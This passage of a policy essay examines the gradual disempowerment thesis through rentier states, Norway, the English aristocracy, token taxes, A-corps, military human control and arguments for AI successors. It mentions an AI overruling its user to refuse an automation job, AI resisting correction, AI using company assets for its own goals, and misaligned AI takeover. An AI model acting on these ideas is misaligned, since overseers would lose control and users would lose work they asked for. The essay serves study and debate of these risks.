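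Suppose an insurer tells an AI to automate its claims department. An AI faithful to the insurer's intent would do the job well, and human oversight would remain intact as long as a manager could stop the system. But 90 clerks would lose whatever leverage they had. A commitment to human agency would help them only if it covered people other than the user. Even then, an AI that refused the job for their sake would be overruling the person it works for, which OpenAI and Anthropic have good reasons not to want. Their statements are therefore more likely to protect users from manipulation, and people from an AI that resists correction, than to stop institutions from needing fewer people.

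Experiments are needed to find out whether they do even that. *Who's in Charge?* could not test either document, because its main sample of conversations dates from December 2025, before both of them. Researchers can use that sample as a baseline for Claude by applying the same rating scales to later conversations. A lower rate of disempowerment potential would be encouraging, but it could also come from other changes to the model or its users. For a cleaner test, a developer could train two versions of a model, one of them without the passages on human agency and oversight, and randomly assign each user to one version for several months.

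The developer would then have to measure more than satisfaction, because users tended to rate conversations with disempowerment potential more highly. It could check whether people with the full version made more decisions they still endorsed later, and whether they could still do their work without the AI. To learn about influence within institutions, it would have to assign the two versions to whole offices and track who made the decisions, how often staff overruled the AI, and whether management listened when they did.

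## Which institutions would keep serving people

According to the gradual disempowerment thesis, governments and employers serve people largely because they need them. An institution is robust if it stays responsive to people even when it no longer needs their work, taxes or obedience.

An institution can survive without being robust. The Roman Senate went on meeting for centuries after the emperors had taken over its decisions. Researchers can test a modern parliament by checking whether its votes change when public opinion does. If support for a policy rises from 40 to 60 per cent, for example, a responsive parliament will usually adopt it within a few years, while one that has merely survived will vote the same way whatever the public thinks.

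Some institutions already serve people they don't need. Rich democracies pay pensions to people who will never work again, and look after people with severe disabilities. This suggests that law, habit and sympathy can explain some of the support that proponents of the disempowerment argument attribute to need. But pensioners vote, workers expect to become pensioners, and most disabled people have relatives who work and pay taxes. The state needs the majority, who want these people looked after. No state has ever been in a position where it needed almost none of its people. The closest historical evidence comes from states that could do without their people's taxes, and from a ruling class that kept its property while new wealth arose elsewhere.

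### States that live on oil

Most oil-rich countries in the Middle East have authoritarian governments, and the theory of the rentier state is an attempt to explain why. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, uses Hazem Beblawi's definition of a rentier state, in which the money comes from abroad, goes straight to the government, and takes only a few people to produce. Oil and copper fit this definition well, but coffee usually doesn't, because growing it employs many people and the growers get the money first.

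A government with enough oil money can avoid taxing its people, and people who pay no tax may be less inclined to demand a say in how the government spends. The government can also use the money to buy support with jobs and subsidies, and to strengthen its security forces. Ross adds a slower mechanism, in which oil makes a country rich without moving its people into the industrial and service jobs that seem to have encouraged demands for democracy elsewhere.

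The argument about taxes comes from early modern England and France, where rulers who wanted more revenue faced demands for representation. Some doubt that it applies elsewhere. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxation in the Middle East had caused revolts but little pressure for democracy.

To test the theory, Ross scored how democratic 113 countries were between 1971 and 1997, from 0 to 10, and checked whether a country's fuel exports, as a share of GDP, predicted its score five years later. He controlled for income, the country's earlier score, the Muslim share of its population and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Fuel exports of about 45 per cent of GDP, roughly the level in Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait, were associated with a score about 1.5 points lower. Mineral exports had a similar effect and food exports did not, as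 the theory predicts.

Ross had less success in explaining oil's effect. When he added a measure of how far governments relied on taxing incomes, profits and sales, oil's estimated effect fell by 17 per cent. If this rough method is right, the link between taxation and representation explains only about a sixth of the effect, although proponents of the gradual disempowerment argument rely heavily on it. He also found no link two or three years after a change in taxes.

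Countries differ in many ways besides oil, and Saudi Arabia might be a monarchy today even without it. One way to address this problem is to compare each country with itself over time. Ross also did this, and reported in a footnote that oil had no significant effect in that comparison.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made this kind of comparison in a 2011 article, using data going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for oil or mineral wealth to hold back democracy. They also individually examined 53 countries that relied on such wealth. As resource income rose, democracy seemed to decline in eight countries and increase in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26.

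Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that treating the long period as a whole had hidden a change. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies, and by one estimate the governments' share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. Andersen and Ross also pointed out that an oil country can become more democratic and still be held back by oil, if similar countries without oil have moved much further towards democracy.

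This explanation fits the theory, because oil can free a government from depending on taxpayers only if the government gets the money. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the year in which the change is assumed to have happened. An extra $2,618 of yearly oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by about one point out of 100 if the break is in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is in 1984. Lall (2017), in *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate*, used a better method of handling missing data and sided with Andersen and Ross.

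Others still disagree. *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (Smith and Waldner, 2021) argues that a set of historical events in the Middle East and North Africa created what looks like a worldwide pattern. Ross's original figures partly support this. When he controlled for whatever else made the Arabian Peninsula different, the effect of oil shrank by about 60 per cent but remained statistically significant. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, suggest that the field may have moved further from a consensus.

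If oil money frees governments from depending on their people, losing it should make them more responsive. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) tested this on 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Before the peak, these countries' democracy scores had followed the general trend among oil producers. Fifteen years after it, they were about 9 percentage points above that trend. Government revenue fell, pro-democracy protests became more common, and elections became more competitive.

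This is some of the best evidence for the theory that governments serve the people they need, but it has two possible explanations. A ruler with less oil money may need taxpayers more, or he may have less to spend on buying loyalty. Only the first explanation supports the theory, and Andersen and colleagues measured total government revenue, which can't distinguish between the two.

Oil money has probably helped authoritarian governments stay in power since about 1980, but it is much less clear that oil money turns democracies into dictatorships. Andersen and Ross mention other studies in which oil income had no average effect on countries that were already democratic. These findings give some reason to hope that a constitution would keep an automated state accountable.

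But an oil state is only partly like an automated one. It can do without its people's taxes, but it still needs soldiers, police officers and clerks. It also controls an oilfield that can't move abroad, whereas a government funded by AI profits might depend on a few companies that could.

The Gulf states complicate the thesis in another way. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, yet they have hardly any political influence. Citizens receive generous benefits, even though the economy needs their labour much less. Proponents can reasonably reply that each foreign worker is easy to replace, and that the ruling families still rely on their citizens' loyalty. But this means that a state's need for labour doesn't protect the labourers unless they can also organise or refuse to work.

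### Why Norway is different

Norway is the worst fit for the rentier theory. In 1995 its fuel exports came to about 13 per cent of GDP, a larger share than in Ecuador, Malaysia or Indonesia, yet it has remained one of the world's most democratic countries. Ross saw no discernible harm from oil in rich countries such as Norway and Britain, and his model also predicts less harm there. If a country of 20 million people finds oil worth $10 billion a year, the model predicts that its democracy score will fall by 0.93 points if its income starts at $800 per person, but by only 0.16 points if it starts at $8,000.

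One likely reason is that democracy came before oil. Norway adopted its constitution in 1814 and gave women the vote on equal terms in 1913, but oil companies didn't find the first major field until 1969. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2007), an early draft of an article by Haber and Menaldo, compiles figures on the sources of Norway's government revenue from 1814 to 2000, and few oil countries have such a long record of politics before oil.

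Norway has also continued to depend on its people. The state takes most of the profit from oil, but it chose not to become a rentier state. It saves the oil money in a fund invested abroad and aims to spend only the fund's expected return. It still taxes wages and purchases heavily, and most Norwegians work outside the oil industry.

Another country might copy the fund without getting the same result. In *Ballots over Barrels*, a study of the new oil state Guyana, Swenson and Schmoll argue that safeguards may result from politicians' willingness to spend money wisely rather than cause it. They add that a government that saves too much may lose power to rivals who care less about democracy.

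Norway is therefore good evidence that voters and politicians can resist relying on oil revenue while people still have useful work. A fully automated country could keep the fund and the spending rule, but it could no longer finance itself mainly by taxing people's wages.

### What happened to the English aristocracy

Kulveit and colleagues take the example of the English landed aristocrats from Millidge's essay. The aristocrats mostly failed to copy the industrialists who overtook them. Their case is relevant to institutions because they lost power even though the law kept protecting their property.

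Suppose land makes up half of a country's wealth and one class owns all of it. If the value of everything else grows tenfold while the value of land stays the same, that class's share of the total falls from half to about 9 per cent, even though it still owns all the land.

Britain's political institutions kept serving landowners for a while. In the early nineteenth century, landowners dominated both houses of Parliament. In 1832 Parliament gave seats to the growing industrial towns, and in 1846 it repealed the Corn Laws, tariffs on imported grain that had kept farm rents high. The House of Lords could still block most laws until 1911, when it gave up its veto under the threat that the King would create enough new peers to outvote it. The House of Lords survived, but it no longer protected landowners.

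Secure ownership of an old source of wealth doesn't guarantee power over a new one, though it may still guarantee comfort. Many aristocratic families kept their houses and some of their land, and their decline took most of a century, which gave them time to invest elsewhere or marry into industrial families.

Industrialists had reasons to treat the aristocrats gently that might not apply to AI-run companies. They owned property too, and many wanted to become landed gentlemen. They also needed workers, who used this leverage to win higher wages and eventually the vote. In an automated economy, ordinary people would be in the aristocrats' position, and no large group of human workers would gain the leverage that ordinary people lost.

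### What each institution depends on

Property rights, elections, courts and security forces all rest on rules that people have to carry out and defend. The table shows where each institution depends on people and what might replace them.

| Institution | What enforces it now | Where it depends on people | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property rights | Registers, courts and police | The government wants owners to keep working and investing | One set of rules for people's property and that of AI-run companies |
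| Elections | Vote counts, courts, and losers who step down | Citizens can strike or protest if a leader ignores the result | Public checks of the count, and government AI that obeys only the certified winner |
| Courts and administration | Officials who carry out laws and rulings | Officials can refuse unlawful orders | AI that refuses such orders, with public records and human review |
| Security forces | Military law and the chain of command | Soldiers and police can refuse to attack citizens | AI that refuses, with several bodies sharing control of it |

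Governments respect property partly because seizing it discourages people from working and investing, which reduces tax revenue. Suppose a government seized $100 billion of its citizens' shares and lost $20 billion a year in taxes as a result. It would be worse off after five years. But if AI did nearly all the work and investing, the government might lose only $1 billion a year, and the losses would take a century to exceed the gain.

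Putting people and AI-run companies under the same property law could help, because companies might see a seizure of people's shares as a threat to themselves. But governments can often seize one group's property while still protecting other owners. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII dissolved England's monasteries and took their land. He and his successors sold much of it to other landowners, whose own position became more secure as a result.

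Making sure that the winner of an election can change policy may be harder than making sure that the votes are counted honestly. Some voting systems already let voters check that the count included their ballot. But Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to depend increasingly on AI for advice about which laws to pass, how to write them and even what existing law means. Voters could then replace the government and still get much the same policies.

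Researchers could start checking now whether elections have less effect on government agencies that rely on AI. After a change of government, they could compare how much spending and enforcement shift in agencies that use a lot of AI and in similar agencies that use little. If the heavily automated agencies changed less over several elections, elections would be losing some of their effect. Those agencies might instead change more, because a new minister could find it easier to redirect an AI system than thousands of reluctant officials.

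Courts have no troops, so they rely on officials to carry out their rulings. Officials also use judgment when a rule would produce an absurd or cruel result. If AI replaced these officials, it could preserve some of these protections by explaining each decision and refusing illegal orders. But whoever controls the AI might also control how it interprets the law, so people would need an independent body to appeal to.

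If people could use AI delegates to appeal an agency's decisions, hearing the appeals could require many more judges. Suppose an agency makes a million decisions a year, people appeal 2 per cent of them, and a judge can hear 200 appeals a year. The agency needs 100 judges. If AI delegates raised the appeal rate to 20 per cent, it would need 1,000. The government would be tempted to let AI decide the appeals as well. Human judges could then check the AI's decisions by rehearing a random 1 per cent of the 200,000 appeals, which would take only ten judges. They would probably catch common errors but miss most of the rare ones, and their findings would matter only if the agency had to correct similar cases.

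Security forces are the hardest institution to make robust. A government can't push its soldiers and police too far, because they may refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow it. In August 1991, coup leaders in Moscow wanted elite troops to storm the Russian parliament building, but the troops refused and the coup collapsed within days.

Ross found that oil exporters spend more of their income on the military but don't have significantly larger forces relative to their workforce. Governments can buy more military power without hiring more soldiers, and AI could greatly increase how much they can buy this way.

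A government that wants thousands of soldiers to fire on a crowd has to persuade or frighten them all, and some may still refuse. Developers could train military AI to refuse to attack peaceful citizens too, but if thousands of machines run the same model, one change to that model can remove the refusal from all of them. Requiring parliament, a court and the executive to approve every change would make this harder, but the public would still rely on a few dozen people with access to the system, whom a leader might bribe, threaten or replace.

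### How redistribution shifts the burden

Kulveit and colleagues warn that protecting people in one societal system can leave them more exposed in another. If AI took most jobs, the government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the government for most of what they had, but it would need very little from them. A worker who annoys the government today still gets her wages from her employer. If her only income were a state payment, the government could threaten to stop it.

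Alaska has a small version of this arrangement. Since 1982 it has paid residents a dividend from its oil fund, almost always once a year. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend's funding, and the state supreme court upheld the veto the next year. Alaskans could vote against politicians who cut the dividend, and most had other income. The cut would have hurt people with neither wages nor savings much more.

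Giving people shares in AI companies would make them depend less on each year's budget but more on property rights. Regulating AI-made culture has a similar drawback, because it gives the government more control over what its voters hear. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that more direct democracy would solve the problem. If AI-driven culture could shift what voters want, a government that followed voters more closely would be more affected by those shifts.

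Redistribution still makes sense, since people without wages have to live on something. But a country also has reason to use several safeguards that don't all depend on the same thing. Suppose it has three, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing in a given decade. If the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same decade once in 1,000 decades on average. If all three work only because the government needs workers, they could fail together when it stops needing them, and having three would offer little more protection than having one.

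### Requiring people to take part

A participation threshold is a legal minimum for human involvement in a decision. For example, a law could require two doctors to agree before a hospital withdraws treatment, whatever its AI system recommends. Kulveit and colleagues propose mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, but expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. Companies gain more by getting around a rule when following it costs them more.

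A threshold for human oversight has to specify more than the presence of a person. A reviewer who must approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. She would need more time, the information to disagree, the authority to stop a decision, and protection from losing her job for stopping one.

Requiring review of fewer decisions would reduce a company's incentive to cheat. If a proper review costs $50 and the company makes a million decisions a year, reviewing all of them costs $50 million, while reviewing the most serious 1 per cent costs $500,000. But the company would then have a reason to classify serious decisions as minor, so someone outside it would have to check the classification.

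The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and welfare. People must be able to monitor, override and stop these systems. These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

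A threshold creates a legal need for people, which lasts only as long as someone enforces the law. It isn't robust by itself, but it could preserve skills and leverage while people build something that is. It is also the easiest of these proposals to test. A government could randomly assign some benefits offices to careful human review and others to AI decisions, with a right of appeal in both, then compare errors, costs and how often reviewers changed a result. To learn about robustness, it would have to include offices that could run well without the reviewers, and check whether managers there still obeyed the reviewers.

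### Taxing the use of AI

In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and that companies often charge by. With a 10 per cent tax, an AI company would owe 10 cents on every dollar of tokens it sold. Each country would tax the AI used there, so countries without their own AI companies would also get revenue.

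They use a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood to explain why governments might need it. The most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of GDP, is

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

where α is the share of income that goes to capital and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks in response to tax. If ε is 1 and capital gets 40 per cent of income, labour taxes can raise at most 37.5 per cent of GDP. If capital gets 90 per cent, they can raise only about 9 per cent.

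To stop AI companies from underreporting tokens, the firms that run their models on large computers would check the count. If they couldn't verify it from outside, they would charge a standard amount based on average use. If that also failed, they would inspect how the model had produced its output. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that people who run models on their own machines remain an unsolved problem.

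The token tax would apply only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. A company that replaced its clerks with AI agents might therefore pay no tax on the agents, so the tax would give it little reason to keep the clerks. Revenue could also be unstable. If the price of tokens fell by 90 per cent and people used five times as many, a percentage tax would bring in half as much.

A more basic problem is that a token tax makes a government depend on AI for revenue. Irwin and colleagues themselves cite rentier states as a warning, and argue that governments should pass the tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Acting early would help get the tax passed, but it wouldn't give a later government a reason to spend the money on people. That would require another safeguard, such as a fund that politicians couldn't easily raid.

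A small country or a single region could try a token tax on consumer subscriptions. Within a year or two, it would learn how much the tax raised, how well the checks worked and how many customers switched to untaxed services. The trial wouldn't show whether a government that got most of its revenue from this tax would still listen to its citizens.

### Legal status for companies that AI runs

When an AI agent causes harm, it can be hard to find out which agent did it and who was responsible. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", to solve this. AI systems would run it, but identifiable people would have to own it. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name.

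Each A-corp would need a digital certificate for its actions to have legal force. A public registry could record what each agent was allowed to do, such as spend up to $10,000 or trade in only one market. Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough companies to join voluntarily. They want the law to require AI agents that take significant public actions to act through A-corps, and to require businesses to check the agents' credentials.

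The registry could also help estimate the AI share missing from national accounts, because A-corps would have to track their own assets. Statisticians could then measure how much property AI systems managed, even though people formally owned it.

Arbel and colleagues respond to the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment. They argue that someone will receive the profits from automation with or without A-corps, perhaps a few AI developers, and that governments could tax A-corps and share the money. They expect politics to deal with other kinds of disempowerment, because people will still be able to vote and regulate AI.

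This reply assumes that elections are robust, which proponents of the thesis doubt. A-corps could also weaken elections. Kulveit and colleagues quote a warning that American corporations already have rights to speak politically and to fund political activity. If A-corps gained the same rights, they could spend their profits on influencing the voters who are supposed to control them. A ban on political spending would help, but American courts might strike it down.

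Human ownership offers some protection, because an owner could withdraw all of an A-corp's money and close it. But Arbel and colleagues note that the owner of a successful A-corp might prefer to let the AI use some of the assets for its own goals, as a kind of salary. Owners who did so might earn more than those who didn't, and over time a growing share of wealth could serve the AI systems' goals while people still legally owned all of it.

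Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise some organisations that software helps to govern, so a single state could run a trial of A-corps. The state could admit a few hundred, cap their assets and forbid them from making political donations. After three years, researchers could check whether victims of harm got compensation faster, how often owners overruled the AI, and whether the A-corps had found ways around the limits. Researchers would learn little from the trial about A-corps large enough to influence the state itself.

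### Human control of military decisions

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported in November that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put that agreement in a written statement after the talks.

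Such an agreement could reduce the danger of a war that no human chose, but it would do much less to protect citizens from their own government. A president who personally commanded an army of machines would satisfy a rule that humans must be involved, and so would an officer who approved a list of 500 targets without reading it. But there would be no soldiers left to refuse an unlawful order, the way soldiers did in Moscow.

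To protect citizens as well, a rule would have to specify how many people must agree, what they need to know, and who can refuse without punishment. It would also have to cover the use of force at home. Governments might accept domestic limits less readily than limits on fighting each other, because domestic limits would restrict their power over their own people. Compliance would also be difficult to check, since a foreign inspector who sees an officer at a screen can't tell whether the officer is deciding anything.

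Armed forces could test a more detailed rule in exercises. Planners could secretly include an unlawful order and record whether anyone with the power to stop it noticed in time. They could then have the commander pass the same order to another unit, to see whether one refusal was enough to stop it. Governments will probably keep the results secret unless a parliament or court can force disclosure.

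## What outcome to aim for

Keeping people involved in decisions can cause serious harm. If a hospital's AI system makes fewer mistakes than its doctors, a law that lets the doctors overrule it will preserve their influence, but some patients will die as a result. Someone who mainly wants people to be well looked after would oppose that law, while someone who wants people to run their own affairs might still support it.

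This is why proponents of the thesis treat the missing goal as a research question. People already give up influence when they board a plane or let a surgeon operate, and few people think this should be prevented. To say which further losses to prevent, researchers need a picture of a future in which AI is extremely capable and people keep the kinds of influence that matter. The proponents admitted in January 2025 that they had no compelling picture of such a future. In May 2025, Douglas wrote that he was mostly working on what "coherent, feasible, positive futures" would look like. He expects the best futures to be the hardest to reach.

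### Whether people should decide

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he wants human values to rule forever, but he doesn't think people have to keep making the decisions. He expects that even in a good future, people will eventually hand most decisions to AI. He would accept that as long as people would agree, on reflection, with how the AI had run things if it ever asked them.

The comfortable population described earlier, for whom AI settles all questions of law, investment and defence, could meet this condition. Some people would still object, because they value deciding for its own sake. A woman can agree with every choice her parents made for her and still wish she had made them herself.

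Anyone who accepts guidance from AI also has to decide how much paternalism to allow. Suppose 100 people want to do something irreversible, such as moving permanently into a virtual world, and 20 of them would regret it. A warning might stop five of the 20. A compulsory six-month wait might stop 15, but it would also delay the 80 people who wouldn't regret the move. A ban would stop all 20, but it would take the choice away from the other 80. Researchers could estimate how many regrets each policy would prevent, but they couldn't determine from that how much freedom is worth giving up to prevent one.

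At the first post-AGI workshop, in July 2025, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed the relationship between parent and child as a model for a world of very unequal minds. He called such relationships "healthy asymmetric" ones, according to Duvenaud's *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*. But most children grow up to be their parents' equals, and evolution gave parents a love for their children that nobody knows how to give an AI. According to Rylan Schaeffer's notes, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, when somebody in the audience asked how to get that love and care started, Ngo said there was a lot of work to do.

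Some restrictions on freedom may be hard to avoid. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours imagined a society that pays every human a basic income. Suppose 1 per cent of the population has four children per couple and everyone else has two. The larger families double in number each generation and make up 56 per cent of the population after seven. If the budget hasn't grown, each person's payment has fallen by more than half. Wiblin thought such a society would probably have to limit births. Duvenaud agreed, and feared that a badly designed system would push everyone to have as many children as possible to keep their share.

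### Human speed, or no AGI at all

Douglas asks whether society could keep running at human speed for a while after AGI arrives. This might matter for elections, for example. If AI made society change ten times as fast, a four-year term would bring as much change as 40 years do now, and voters would be judging promises made under very different conditions. AI could still search for drugs at full speed while laws and court rulings took effect at a pace people could follow. But a country that did this alone might fall behind its rivals.

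Even if AI development were deliberately slowed, change could still be far too fast for people to keep up. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode recorded in July 2026, describe "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, spread its power widely and keep the process reversible. Economic growth would still roughly double every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. That could make the process harder to reverse, because most people would have lost their working skills and the bargaining power they had when their work was needed.

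Not building AGI would avoid this, but people would go without whatever cures and wealth it might have brought. A ban would also have to hold for a very long time. If it had a 2 per cent chance of failing each year, it would have only a 36 per cent chance of lasting 50 years. Making it more reliable would require inspectors with great power over everyone else's computers. Beatrice Erkers of the Existential Hope programme presented a middle course at the July 2025 workshop, in which countries coordinate to limit AI that acts on its own and keep using AI as a tool. That would preserve more of the benefits, but inspectors would have to distinguish a powerful tool from an agent, which is harder than checking whether a data centre is running.

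### Accepting AI successors

All these options assume that people should remain in some form, but some have argued that replacing people with AI could be good. The commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?* traces this idea to the computer scientists Hans Moravec (1988) and Marvin Minsky (1994).

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that we should engineer our own extinction and leave the planet's resources to artificial creatures. Its first premise is that if we can make the world much better for future generations at a small cost to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do so. Its second is that we may soon be able to create artificial creatures with whatever traits we choose, including the capacity for better lives than ours. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a step in the argument, for example by denying that such creatures would have lives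 at all, that extinction is a small cost, or that a better world for somebody else can justify it.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton relies more on prediction. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports four claims from one of his talks: the world has no consensus on how to run itself, researchers will eventually create true intelligence, it will surpass human intelligence, and power will flow to the most intelligent agents. In *The future of AI*, Sutton calls AI the inevitable next big step in the universe's development and says we should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Even if all four claims are right, they don't establish that the result is good or that we shouldn't try to delay it, as we do with death.

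*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reduces the disagreement to one number, λ, which sets how much the welfare of AI systems counts. Suppose human welfare falls by 90 units while AI systems gain 500. Total welfare falls by 90 if AI is only a tool (λ = 0), but rises by 410 if AI systems are our valid descendants (λ = 1). The paper also suggests that advanced AI and augmented humans might come to share preferences, since both would be modelling the same physical world. This seems doubtful, because agents can agree about the facts and still want different outcomes, as two chess players do.

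The manner of extinction matters too. Émile Torres distinguishes three positions in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025). On equivalence views, human extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad. On further-loss views, it is also bad because of everything that will never exist afterwards. On pro-extinctionist views, it would be better if humanity no longer existed. If gradual disempowerment led people to live in great comfort and slowly have fewer children until nobody was left, there might be nothing wrong with this on an equivalence view, but it could still be a catastrophe on a further-loss view.

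In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin put a stronger case to Duvenaud. AI systems may one day have wellbeing and preferences of their own, which people might ignore for ever. Someone who expected that could reasonably prefer AI to take over. Duvenaud replied that it would be a happy coincidence if giving up control were the best thing to do. He expects competition to favour successors that care about growth, and these might mistreat AI systems of their own. He also thinks people care more about the distant future than they first suppose. The idea of another race running the Earth in 1,000 years did not trouble him until he asked himself on which day before then his descendants would be killed, starved or replaced.

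Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that support for replacing humanity with AI may spread because it comforts people who build AI and know the risks, by letting them see themselves as heroes. He acknowledges that this has no bearing on whether the view is true. His direct objections to the view are more useful. Supporters often argue that some form of succession might someday be good, then treat that as a defence of whatever form competition produces. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so replacement would probably need force or trickery. Nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule out that replacing humanity would destroy everything of value.

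The last objection is a reason to wait. People who stay in charge can hand over control to AI later, once they know more about AI minds, but if humanity goes extinct, the decision can't be reversed. Waiting has a downside if AI systems are already suffering, so the case for it is much stronger when people also investigate that possibility and act on what they find.

Douglas regards succession as a question of values outside the original thesis. He worries that work on it could backfire, because he expects the topic to become a messy cultural fight. But the topic is hard to leave out altogether, since belief in succession could itself disempower people. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns that an ideology urging humanity to give up setting its own goals may soon gain support.

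### Why there is no fixed starting point

Even if people settled all of this and agreed that society should serve human wishes, they would still have to say which wishes, because institutions help shape what people wish for.

Suppose people want 80 units of privacy on a scale from 0 to 100, and institutions give them 20. Each year, institutions respond to public demand and close 30 per cent of the gap. People also get used to what they have and want less, which closes another 10 per cent. What people want and what they get meet at 65. If the two rates are swapped, they meet at 35. In both cases less than 1 per cent of the original gap remains after ten years, and a survey would find everyone satisfied. A researcher who measured only how well institutions matched people's wishes would give both societies the same high score.

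Some changes in what people want may still be acceptable. Douglas points out that healthy democracies need citizens who want constitutions and law enforcement, and that citizens learn to want these partly from the institutions themselves. People can also vote against their own long-term interests. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to look only at individuals and conclude that more democracy is the answer. Looking only at civilisation as a whole is also a mistake, because it can lead someone to say that we *are* civilisation and so can't lose control of it. He wants a "friendly Leviathan", a state or society strong enough to hold people together but not so strong that it overrides them.

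Fixing today's wishes as the standard would avoid the circle, but most of us would consider it a disaster if people in the year 1000 had locked in their values. We judge past societies by how far their values are from ours, so the past looks worse the further back we go, and a future with different values would look worse too. Duvenaud calls this a moral optical illusion. Wiblin objected that this argument assumes there are no objective moral facts. If ethics is more like science, locking in the beliefs of any one century would preserve its errors. Duvenaud answered that even if there are moral facts, successors shaped by competition might not care about them. He would lock in only broad, abstract values, which leaves open who decides how abstract they should be.

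### A theory of agents made of agents

Douglas hopes a mathematical theory could describe this two-way influence. Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, sets out what it would need. He starts from the fact that companies consist of departments and states consist of citizens, and that it is often useful to treat both the whole and its parts as agents with goals. He has three requirements:

1. The theory should use the same kind of mathematical object at every level. In a theory where agents vote and the result is a contract, the whole is a different kind of thing from its parts.
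2. It should be able to describe real situations, such as a whole that gains agency at its members' expense.
3. Its objects should have something like beliefs and goals.

Kulveit finds that existing theories meet some of these requirements. Cartesian Frames, a formalism by Scott Garrabrant, suits actions better than goals. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, is more promising to him because it expresses nearly everything as beliefs, which a company and its employees could both have. He compares the subject to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals and gamblers each understood parts of it but nobody had formalized it mathematically. Ideally, the new theory could also define what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts.

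A commenter doubted that one formalism would be enough, because people who study economies or minds usually combine several tools. The commenter also suggested that the key question was still whether the agent at the top was aligned. Kulveit replied that the higher level need not be more powerful, and gave the example of a university's tea appreciation society, which has some agency but much less than its members.

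Douglas suggests that a good theory should explain why the US Constitution doesn't lead to the centralisation of power. The theory would also have to explain why some power did centralise. Federal spending grew from about 3 per cent of GDP in the late 1920s to more than 20 per cent today, although no president has managed to abolish elections or Congress. It should also explain why similar rules failed elsewhere, as in Argentina, which based much of its 1853 constitution on the American one and whose army carried out six coups between 1930 and 1976.

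A successful theory would have to predict cases that weren't used to build it, especially what happens when AI replaces the people inside an institution. Explaining known history is too easy a test, since a flexible theory can fit almost anything afterwards. James Madison argued in 1788 that each branch of government would resist the others because ambitious officials would defend their own powers. Suppose the president, Congress and the courts all came to rely on the same AI adviser. If Madison was right, the branches might stop checking each other even though no law had changed. If written rules are mainly what keeps the branches in check, little would change. A theory that couldn't predict which of these would happen wouldn't help us design an automated government.

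### When reducing one danger increases another

A goal also has to guide choices between dangers, because gradual disempowerment would happen alongside other dangers. Douglas considers a government that moves all advanced AI into a single nationalised laboratory. He guesses that this would make misuse less likely and reduce racing between developers, which would lower the risk of misaligned AI. But it might make a coup more likely, society would by default do less to harden itself against AI, and citizens could lose power to the state even without a coup.

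He gives no numbers. The ones below are invented to show what the choice depends on:

| Danger | Several laboratories | One nationalised laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over | 10% | 6% |
| Catastrophic misuse | 5% | 2% |
| Coup | 3% | 7% |
| Citizens gradually lose power to the state | 20% | 28% |

If we ignore overlaps, the first three rows add up to 18 per cent with several laboratories and 15 per cent with one, so nationalisation looks better. If we add the last row and treat a gradual loss of power as half as bad as the other dangers, the totals are 28 and 29, and nationalisation looks slightly worse. The totals are equal when a gradual loss of power is three-eighths as bad as the other dangers. Two people could accept every number in the table and still disagree about nationalisation if only one of them would be content in a well-run society without a say in how it is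 run.

The risks in these rows also affect each other. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he thinks the likeliest course is a gradual loss of influence followed by a fast one, such as a coup once much of the military runs on AI. If so, gradual loss of influence (the last row) would make a coup (the third row) more likely over time. Having soldiers and civil servants inside the laboratory, each able to refuse an order, might reduce both risks, but it could also slow the laboratory enough to restart the race with other countries.

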